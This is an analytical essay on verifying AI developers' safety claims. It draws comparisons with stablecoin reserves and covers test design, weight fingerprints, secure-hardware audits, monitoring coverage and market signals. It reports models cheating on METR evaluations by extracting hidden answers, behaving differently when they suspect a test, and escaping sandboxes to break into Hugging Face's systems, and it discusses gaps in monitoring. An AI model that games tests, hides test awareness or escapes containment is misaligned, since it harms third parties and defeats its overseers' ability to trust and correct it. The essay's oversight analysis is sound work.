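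OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited, monitored use and a way to stop it. This is reasonable, and monitored use did expose the problem here. But staff were in effect running the missing test on live systems, and one failure reached the public. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other programmers had already seen the model's method, and they used it in their own work.

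Tests can also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses. If a model does something once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has less than a 10 percent chance of showing it (1 − 0.9999^1000).

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a test of the final version may not produce a usable result. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model can complete half the time.

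The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated its attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
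| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would have accurately reported the result of METR's usual method, but readers would not have known how uncertain it was.

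### Models that recognise tests

METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment. Many recent models can detect, at least sometimes, that they are being tested, so the results can be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. The company explained that the model had often said it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

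A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Researchers look for this with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. A summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness* reports results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In about 29 percent of transcripts, researchers found signs that the model privately suspected a test. They found clear signs of awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, and in about six out of seven of those, the model's written output gave no hint of it. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it could understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

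More recent models have higher rates on a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the internal signs connect the model's awareness to a definite choice it made. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2:

| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
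|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its safety results overstate its safety, and readers can't tell from the 43 percent by how much.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour might change when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to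 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 might cheat in more than 34 percent of attempts when it doesn't suspect a test, since it may have suspected one in some attempts even without the added line.

Unlike a bank balance, an AI model can behave differently when it is inspected, so test results can mislead even if nobody at the developer meant them to. Choosing a random date would have hindered Tether in 2017, but it doesn't help when a model recognises a test from its contents. In its guidance, Anthropic asks its models to behave the same whether or not they think someone is testing them. Testers can also make their tests more like ordinary work, as OpenAI did when it replayed situations from real internal use.

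### A fingerprint of the weights

No technical method yet guarantees that a model will behave the same way inside and outside a test. It is easier to show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The simplest tool for this is a hash function, which crypto exchanges use to prove what they owe customers.

1. The tester runs the file of weights through a hash function and puts the resulting fingerprint in the test report.
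2. Later, someone with access to the developer's servers does the same with the weights that the servers are using.
3. If the fingerprints match, the two files are identical.

The calculation takes little computation compared with running a large model, and the developer can publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights. But the match covers only the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same fingerprint although their safeguards differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors as one underlying model too, so those two would also share a fingerprint. A developer could hash the system prompt and the filter software separately to cover more of the system.

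Fingerprints can also be too strict. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed copy may behave almost identically, but its fingerprint is completely different. Unless an outsider carries out the second step, the public also has to trust the developer about which file its servers are using.

### Tests inside secure hardware

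Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot see into or change while it runs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the chip records what software runs there, and that a user can get that record from the chip instead of relying on its operator. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to connect a test result to a running model.

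1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The chip starts a known program in the sealed area and signs a record of it. The developer and the auditor check this record before they send anything.
3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted, so neither can read the other's material.
4. The program runs the tests. The chip then signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
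5. When a customer uses the model later, a sealed area loads the weights and stops if their fingerprint differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

This is stronger than a fingerprint in a report because the last step lets customers check for themselves that their answers came from the tested weights.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype around a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which they compressed to fit. The prototype ran the model about 100 times more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip AI companies normally use. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio appears to leave out the extra cost of the sealed area. At the prices they list, the full prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents.

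Most of the extra cost arose because the prototype ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. A test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the sealed area itself adds much less. On a secure GPU with a model of similar size, it cut tokens per second by 15 percent for a single request and by under 3 percent for 64 simultaneous requests. Both studies used models that fit on one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues described running a model across chips as a limitation of secure GPUs in 2025.

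The method depends on trusting the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found several attacks on such chips. The method also covers only the requests that go through the sealed area, so a developer could serve its customers this way while its own staff used a different, untested model. *Cove* notes that earlier projects built a custom protocol for each kind of audit and so had to establish trust again for every new arrangement.

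Developers can use the same hardware to show that a safeguard ran. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a developer runs an AI agent and an open-source filter in a sealed area, and users receive signed proof that the filter's code ran before the agent responded. Users would receive this proof even if the filter caught almost nothing.

Safety tests have this problem too, because a signature shows which test ran, not whether the test was good. *Auditing the Audit* describes five kinds of technical fault that can silently change or reverse an audit's conclusion. For example, a program that should alter the test questions may leave them unchanged, or a program that reads the model's answers may misread them. The study checked five safety benchmarks on two models, and none of the ten combinations gave a confirmed result. If Schnabl's auditor brought a program that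 misread answers, the chip would sign the wrong score.

### Testing a service by its answers

An outsider with no access to the servers can compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to offer. Researchers developed methods for this mainly because resellers can charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study in which about 46 percent of unofficial services failed such a check. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers typical of a small Chinese model.

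*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Suppose a tester asks the genuine model 1,000 times to pick a number from one to ten, and it picks seven 60 percent of the time. The tester then asks the suspect service 50 times, and it picks seven 30 percent of the time. If the service were running the genuine model, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

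Miao and colleagues asked five such questions 50 times each. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time, and each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Across the 16 recent models they tried, the test could generally distinguish even models from the same family.

A service that substitutes another model only some of the time is harder to catch. When a substitute handled 30 percent of requests, Zhang and colleagues detected the substitution in 85 percent of cases, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest cases. These rates are for pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the method to work.

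Compressed copies are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained programs to recognise models by their writing. Such programs can tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, but theirs did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its compressed copy. Log probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each token was, reveal such differences much better, but many companies don't provide them.

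A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same model, their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in compression and software. Miao and colleagues found that even a minor change in settings could trigger an alarm for some models. A dishonest service may still pass the test if it recognises the test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

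These methods are also harder to use when the developer itself is under examination, because they usually treat its official service as the trusted reference. If the developer replaced the model there, the reference would change too. Testers could get around this by recording the model's answers during the safety tests and comparing them with the product's answers months later. They would probably notice a switch to a different model, but they might miss a little extra training that weakened the model's refusals without changing the numbers it picks most often.

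## Do the safeguards cover every place the models run?

Safeguards do not always cover every place the models run, so even a monitor that works well may not be running where a problem starts. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests that OpenAI's main monitors did not cover. OpenAI monitored much of its other work and had said so, but outsiders had no breakdown of which work it did not monitor.

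### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but some got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. The breach was mainly carried out by a research model that OpenAI used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

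Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage |
| By 8 July | The cybersecurity tests have resumed |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
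| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its monitoring had not reached all work with tools |

OpenAI therefore found out nine days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face told the public.

### Which work did the monitors watch?

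The monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Before July, OpenAI used them on many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also used them on what it calls "a significant majority" of the work its coding agents did inside the company, but not on the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all its "standard" internal coding agents. Someone who had read only that answer would probably have expected the monitoring to cover more than a majority.

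In its August post, OpenAI said that it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their training, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledged that its monitoring efforts "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools".

Starting with the riskiest work makes sense when monitoring takes a lot of compute. But OpenAI had judged that work risky because it combined capable models with tools and network access, and the cybersecurity tests also used capable models with tools. OpenAI may have thought the sandbox made the tests safe enough. When the sandbox failed, there was no monitoring as a backup.

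OpenAI had reduced other safeguards for these tests to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, since refusals would hide the ability being tested. It is a weaker reason to go without a monitor, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what the model can do, so the test would still have worked.

Several protections were missing at once. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. So the models were unusually likely to misbehave in the same tests that lacked monitors.

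A high coverage figure can be misleading if the unmonitored work is riskier than the rest. Suppose a company monitors 95 percent of its agents' work, and the other 5 percent is 100 times as likely to go wrong. About 84 percent of incidents (500 out of every 595) would start in the unmonitored part.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is decent evidence that coverage was the main problem, but the estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because it is for the system OpenAI had in late August, not the one it had in July. By late August, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

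An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The team correctly identified the unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of that finding. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### The comparison with Silicon Valley Bank

Before March 2023, USDC's holders knew that Silicon Valley Bank held some of Circle's cash, but not that it held $3.3 billion. OpenAI's statements about monitoring were similarly general. On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the break-in, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model that had got around its restrictions. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about that model, which was in limited internal use, but did not say whether monitors were running on the cybersecurity tests.

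In both cases the general disclosure was true, and the trouble came from a part that it did not break down.

The two gaps came to light differently. USDC's holders began redeeming within hours of the bank's failure, and Circle published the amount that same night. OpenAI has no token holders who can redeem when they doubt its monitoring. Its gap came to light because its models broke into another company and OpenAI then investigated. OpenAI published its statement about coverage four weeks after announcing its part in the break-in. Circle had the easier job, since it only had to look up a balance, while OpenAI had to reconstruct months of its agents' activity.

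A percentage is also less useful for judging monitoring than for judging reserves. Circle had 8 percent of its reserves at the failed bank, so it could lose at most that share there. But if 8 percent of an AI company's agents work without a monitor, that figure doesn't limit how much harm they could do.

### The pause and the wider monitoring

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

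OpenAI now based its monitoring requirement on the type of work and the model's capability. It required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that used tools. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

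This is a much better promise than a general statement that the company monitors its models, because someone with the logs could check it. They could list every tool-using evaluation of a model at Sol's level and look for any that ran without a monitor.

OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. Even if everyone meets these limits, the agents could continue for up to an hour after detection.

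In October, METR reported that outside testers had found further gaps in the monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described what the company now monitors and how. Probes that read a model's internal activity run first, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

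### A promise with a condition

OpenAI knew in July that it had not put monitors on the cybersecurity tests. In an earlier dispute, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a safeguard was required at all.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for classifying dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards this rating required against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The allegation matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

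OpenAI had added other safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withheld the full access that would let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskier cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. These measures make it harder for people to misuse the model, but The Midas Project was asking about measures against the model acting badly on its own. A general statement that OpenAI had added safeguards for a high-risk model would therefore have been true but would not have addressed the complaint.

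OpenAI said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

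The condition is reasonable because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

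The two readings of the framework give different answers only if the model lacked autonomy:

| | High cybersecurity risk is enough | Long-range autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | Safeguards due | Safeguards due |
| The model lacks it | Safeguards due | No safeguards due |

A checker would have to accept both OpenAI's reading of the framework and its view of the model to clear the company. A regulator or court could settle what the framework means, but nobody could settle with certainty whether OpenAI was right about the model, because no accepted test existed.

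A promise like this needs a rule for when the test is inconclusive. If the safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model lacks autonomy, an outsider can check whether the developer has done so. But a developer with poor tests can keep releasing models without safeguards if they're required only after someone shows that the model has autonomy. OpenAI used the first approach with Astra in August, when it widened the monitoring because the model might have reached the critical level. Under the 30-minute rule, staff are likewise expected to pause the work unless they can show that the alert was false.

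OpenAI's position was also weak because its clarification came out with the model, so it can't show what the company had promised beforehand. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tether's holders had to compare versions of the company's website to notice that its wording had changed in 2019. A developer can make such comparisons much easier by publishing dated versions of its framework with the changes marked.

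The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have published a finding since.

### What should a safeguard disclosure contain?

OpenAI now publishes more than it used to about things that go wrong. In September 2026, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. Such reports are valuable, but they can include only what somebody noticed. If a company reports no incidents in its capability tests, readers need to know how much of the testing was monitored to judge whether incidents were more likely absent or missed.

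A coverage disclosure would start with a list of workloads, the kinds of work the models do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is a useful first division but too coarse on its own, because research includes both the training runs that OpenAI monitored before July and the cybersecurity tests that it didn't. The invented example below covers one month at one company. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour.

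| Workload | Agent-hours | Share monitored | Main exception | Monitor downtime | Who can switch the monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with tools | 500,000 | 98% | Small experimental models | 6 hours | Head of security and one other manager |
| Capability tests | 20,000 | 40% | Tests with safeguards reduced | None | The team running the test |
| Employees' agents | 300,000 | 95% | Two older tools | 2 hours | Head of security |
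| Customers' agents | 1,180,000 | 100% | None | None | Head of security |

This company could truthfully say that it monitors 98 percent of its agents' work, even though most of its capability tests run without a monitor. Those tests hardly affect the figure because they take up only 1 percent of the hours. Another problem, shown in the last column, is that the team that wants its test to finish can also switch the monitor off.

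For each exception, the company should give the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. Without an end date, a temporary exception for an old tool can become permanent. The list also has to be complete, because a workload the company leaves out doesn't lower any of the percentages. A checker could look for omissions by comparing the total with the company's records of chip use.

Downtime matters most if the agents keep working while the monitor is down. A monitor that is down for six hours in a month still runs 99 percent of the time, but a fast agent can do a lot in those six hours. A company could avoid this by making the agents stop whenever the monitor does, and it should state in its disclosure whether it does so.

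Customers may be able to switch a safeguard off. OpenAI lets users of its Codex agent decide for each project which websites, if any, the agent may visit. This is useful for programmers, but it means a customer's protection depends on the settings, so the company should publish the default and how many customers change it.

The disclosure should also name who can restart work after a pause. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests resumed within four days of the July outage, before the company understood what its agents had been doing. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

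None of these figures measures how well the monitor works. A company could reach 100 percent coverage with a cheap monitor that catches almost nothing, and a published coverage target might encourage this. So the company should also report how many planted or recorded incidents the monitor caught, and for which workloads.

A fair objection to publishing all this is that a detailed list of unmonitored work would help anyone who wanted to misuse the models. Audit firms made a similar argument against naming the banks that hold stablecoin reserves. A company could publish the shares for broad types of work and give the exact list of exceptions only to an auditor or regulator. The types would still have to be narrow enough that capability tests aren't hidden in a larger total, as the deposit at Silicon Valley Bank was.

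Developers could produce such a list before a training run as well as after an incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI must have gathered much of the information needed in July and August, when its staff went through the paused workloads one by one.

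## What reveals a shortfall when safety has no market price?

When an AI developer falls short on safety, insiders and outside investigators are the most likely to reveal it, often late. Anyone can watch a stablecoin's price, and USDC's fell within hours once holders doubted Circle. But Tether's USDT mostly stayed close to a dollar while Tether's accounts held too little cash, so a market price is a less reliable warning than the USDC episode suggests.

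### Why a stablecoin's price carries information

A dollar stablecoin is supposed to be worth one dollar, so if it trades at 97 cents, something is wrong. A reader learns much less from a share that trades at $97, because nobody has promised that it will be worth $100.

Holders can sell a stablecoin at any hour, so their doubts can lower its price within minutes. When the price slips, traders can easily profit by buying the coin and redeeming it at face value, so if they don't, they probably doubt that the issuer will pay. Holders also have a reason to pay attention, because they lose money if the reserves are missing.

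A safety claim has none of these features.

| Feature | Stablecoin | AI safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known value | One dollar | No agreed amount of safety work |
| Tradable claim | Holders sell tokens to each other day and night | Nobody owns a piece of a safety budget that they could sell |
| Redemption | The issuer pays a dollar for a token | Nobody can hand back a promise and receive the missing tests or chips |
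| Who bears the loss | Mostly the holders | Often people who bought nothing |

Customers pay mainly for what a model can do for them, and any harm it causes may fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the tests that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would probably never have used the model.

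Suppose a disaster that would cause $100 billion of harm has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent it. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. But if losing $5 billion would bankrupt the developer, its owners expect to lose only $5 million a year without the safeguard. They would save money by leaving it out, and a price that reflected only their losses would reward them for doing so.

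### USDT's price while Tether was short

The CFTC found that Tether's own accounts held too little cash on 573 of the 791 days from 2 September 2016 to 1 November 2018. For the first seven months of that period, USDT had no proper market price in dollars. According to *What keeps stablecoins stable?* (Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj, 2023), the first secondary market between USDT and the dollar opened on the exchange Kraken in April 2017. From then until March 2020, USDT traded on average about a fifth of a cent below a dollar, and 9.6 cents below at its lowest.

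*When the Peg Breaks*, an undergraduate thesis (Moroño Moreno, 2026), lists the days since July 2017 on which USDT closed at least two cents above or below a dollar. Up to 1 November 2018, there were 18 such days out of 489. Tether must have been short of cash on at least 271 of those 489 days to reach the CFTC's total, even if it was short on every day before July 2017. So on at least 253 days, Tether was short of cash and USDT still closed within two cents of a dollar.

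One of those days was 14 September 2017, the day before the accountants' check, when the money in Tether's own accounts covered only about a seventh of the tokens.

Closing prices can hide a brief panic. The same thesis records USDC's fall in March 2023 as a gap of 3.2 cents, although the token traded as low as 86 cents that weekend. But Tether's reserves were short throughout the summer of 2017, which gave traders plenty of time to react.

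The price of Tether's stablecoin, USDT, fell sharply in April 2017 and October 2018. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj link both falls to banking trouble that led Bitfinex to suspend dollar deposits. On 15 October 2018, USDT dropped to about 92.5 cents, its lowest since April 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Price of 'Stable' Cryptocurrency Tether Tanks to 18-Month Low*. CoinDesk mentioned reports that traders were losing faith in Tether's dollar holdings.

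This was a partial success for the market, which reacted before New York's attorney general made her case public in April 2019. But traders were reacting to a visible problem at Bitfinex, and their alarm did not last. By 18 October USDT was again closing within two cents of a dollar. It also closed within two cents on each of the eleven days after 2 November, when hundreds of millions of dollars of reserves went to Bitfinex.

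Even published facts had little lasting effect on USDT's price. Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley note in *Public information and stablecoin runs* (2024) that Tether's lawyers said during the New York case that dollar assets backed 74 percent of the tokens. They describe a sharp fall when the attorney general announced the case, but Moroño Moreno's list has no USDT closing price as far as two cents from a dollar between mid-January 2019 and March 2020. The CFTC published its findings in October 2021, and Qadi, Gong and Medda found in *Stablecoin Runs as Safe-Asset Stress Signals* (2026) that USDT stayed within about a cent of a dollar in daily data for 2021 to 2025.

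### Was the price wrong?

A token's price depends on whether holders expect to be able to redeem it for a dollar, and Tether says it never failed to meet a redemption request. Much of the missing cash was at Bitfinex and eventually arrived. So the price may have been a fair guide to whether holders would be paid, though it was a poor guide to whether Tether was keeping its promise to hold the cash itself.

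Redemption also hides a partial shortfall. Suppose an issuer has only 90 cents for each token but still pays a dollar to everyone who asks. A trader who knows this can profit by buying tokens at 99 cents and redeeming them, which pushes the price back towards a dollar. To profit from the shortfall itself, the trader has to borrow tokens, sell them and hope to buy them back for less after a run. Borrowing a million tokens at 5 percent a year costs $50,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the price falls to 90 cents that year, the expected gain from the fall is only $10,000.

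Most holders don't investigate. Economists call a claim "information-insensitive" when people can use it without asking what is behind it, as they do with money in a bank account. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) explains that panics start when such a claim becomes information-sensitive, meaning that people can no longer use it without asking. Its example is the Reserve Primary Fund, a large US money market fund that fell 3 percent below a dollar a share in 2008. Mass withdrawals followed. Gollakota, in *Stablecoins*, likewise expects most tokens to trade close to a dollar in calm conditions, and the weaker ones to trade lower only under stress.

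USDC's fall in 2023 fits this account, since its holders started to redeem after a bank had publicly failed. If some early sellers were better informed, as Du and colleagues suggest, the price may also have revealed a little nonpublic information. But on the whole, stablecoin prices seem much better at spreading known facts than at uncovering hidden ones. Without a price, AI safety lacks a quick warning of problems that have already come to light, but it is less clear that a price would have exposed the hidden ones.

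### Does disclosure calm a run or start one?

If prices react mostly to known facts, publishing more facts could cause the run an issuer wants to avoid. Ahmed and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which each holder has a rough private estimate of the reserves and decides whether to redeem. The issuer fails if holders ask for more than the reserves would sell for, so each holder also has to guess what the others will do.

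A public report gives all holders the same information, and each knows that the others have it too. If holders already trusted the reserves, the report lowers the risk of a run by making them more confident that others will stay. If they already had doubts, it can raise the risk by making them more confident that others will leave. Disclosure is more likely to raise the risk when turning tokens into dollars is cheap.

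A small doubt about the issuer's survival can be enough to make holders sell. *Information Structures in Stablecoin Markets* (Zhu, 2024) gives a related model in which holders can sell a token for $1 or keep it. If they keep it, they get 1 + η dollars if the issuer survives, where η is the return from holding the token, and nothing if the issuer fails. Keeping the token is better only if the chance of failure is below η/(1 + η), which is about 4.8 percent for a return of 5 percent.

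Zhu also finds that precise private information can make runs more likely when reserves are strong. This might help explain why opaque stablecoins such as USDT have held up. If holders have very different impressions of the reserves, they are less likely to run at the same time.

The evidence is weaker than the theory. Doubts about USDT's reserves grew in October 2018, and Ahmed and colleagues compared its price over the next nine months with a statistical estimate of what the price would have been if they hadn't. USDT was on average 0.9 cents away from a dollar, nine times the estimated 0.1 cents. But the average had been 1.1 cents in the months before October, so USDT was closer to a dollar after the doubts grew. The ninefold difference depends on the estimate that USDT would otherwise have become almost perfectly stable.

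The result for Dai is more convincing. After Dai's issuer began accepting large amounts of USDC as backing in 2020, the average gap fell from 1.1 cents to 0.8, and then to 0.1 once holders could swap the two tokens directly. However, this shows the effect of better reserves and a new way to trade, not the effect of disclosure.

The prospect of disclosure can also change what issuers do. *Runs transparency and regulation* (2024) argues that an issuer that expects holders to see its reserves has a reason to keep more of them in assets it can sell quickly. This effect could well carry over to AI. A developer that knows it will have to publish a list of its unmonitored workloads has a reason to monitor more of them first.

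The danger of a run applies much less to AI developers. USDC's holders had reason to fear being last in the queue to redeem, but a model's customers face no such queue. If half of them leave, the safeguards for the other half still work. Investors are a partial exception, since a developer that loses its funding might cut its safety team. Even so, fear of a run is a poor reason for an AI developer to keep a shortfall secret. A better reason is that disclosing it could help attackers.

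### Who would lose money instead?

Several other signals could reveal part of what a market price would. They differ in who has money at stake and in how well they reflect the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

| Signal | Who loses money if safety is overstated | How fast it comes | Can it register a rare catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance premiums | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | When the insurer sets or renews the policy | Only up to the limit |
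| Share prices | Shareholders, up to the value of their shares | Within seconds of public news | Hardly |
| Prediction markets | Traders who bet that things were safe | Within minutes | Poorly |
| Rewards for finding flaws | The developer, by the amount of the reward | When someone finds a flaw | Only through flaws that could lead to one |
| Incident reports | Nobody, unless a law adds a penalty | After something goes wrong | Only through near misses |
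| Whistleblowers | The developer, if a regulator fines it | Possibly before any harm | Yes, if an insider sees that a safeguard is missing |

### Insurance

An insurer that covers an AI developer has money at stake before anything goes wrong, so it has a reason to inspect safeguards and charge more when they are weak. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who has founded an institute to promote AI audits, expects insurers to push for them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Insurers could require an audit before they cover a developer, or before they sell interruption insurance to a business that depends on AI.

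Brundage said in January 2026 that insurance was "moving quickly", but he was mainly describing what insurers might do. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, helps fund his institute. A policy against interruptions pays out when, say, a bank's AI system stops working, so its premium would reflect the system's reliability more than the chance that the model helps someone attack the bank.

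A fair premium also doesn't reflect losses above the policy's limit. If the developer is insured for up to $500 million, the earlier disaster, with its one-in-1,000 yearly chance and $100 billion cost, adds about $500,000 to the premium. It would add the same amount if it cost a trillion dollars.

The insurer would also struggle to estimate the chance of a disaster. If it were really one in 100 a year, ten years would still pass without a disaster about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10), so the insurer couldn't tell from a good ten-year safety record which estimate was right.

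An insurer that can't price a risk can exclude it from its policies. A general exclusion for AI losses would show that the insurer found them hard to predict, but it would apply equally to careful and careless developers. It would also remove the insurer's reason to find out which developers were careful.

### Share prices

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A share is in one respect a better source of information than a stablecoin, because it has no fixed value and so gives investors a reason to study the company even when nothing is wrong.

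But they study it mainly to predict profits. A developer that skips two months of testing may reach customers sooner and be worth more, at least until something fails. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing everything lowers a shareholder's expected annual return by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to detect among the share price's ordinary daily movements. The effect is even smaller at a company like Google, where AI development is one part of a much larger business.

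Researchers can measure how an AI incident affects a share price, but they have to estimate what the price would have been without the incident, as Ahmed and colleagues did for USDT. If a developer announces a security breach and a popular new model in the same week, the two effects are hard to separate. Such a study would also cover only incidents that became public.

A stock market listing may help more through the threat of legal action. Brundage told Kahn that a listed AI company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if something later went wrong and its shares fell sharply. Managers who fear this might check their safety claims more carefully, even if the share price hadn't reflected any problem beforehand.

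### Prediction markets

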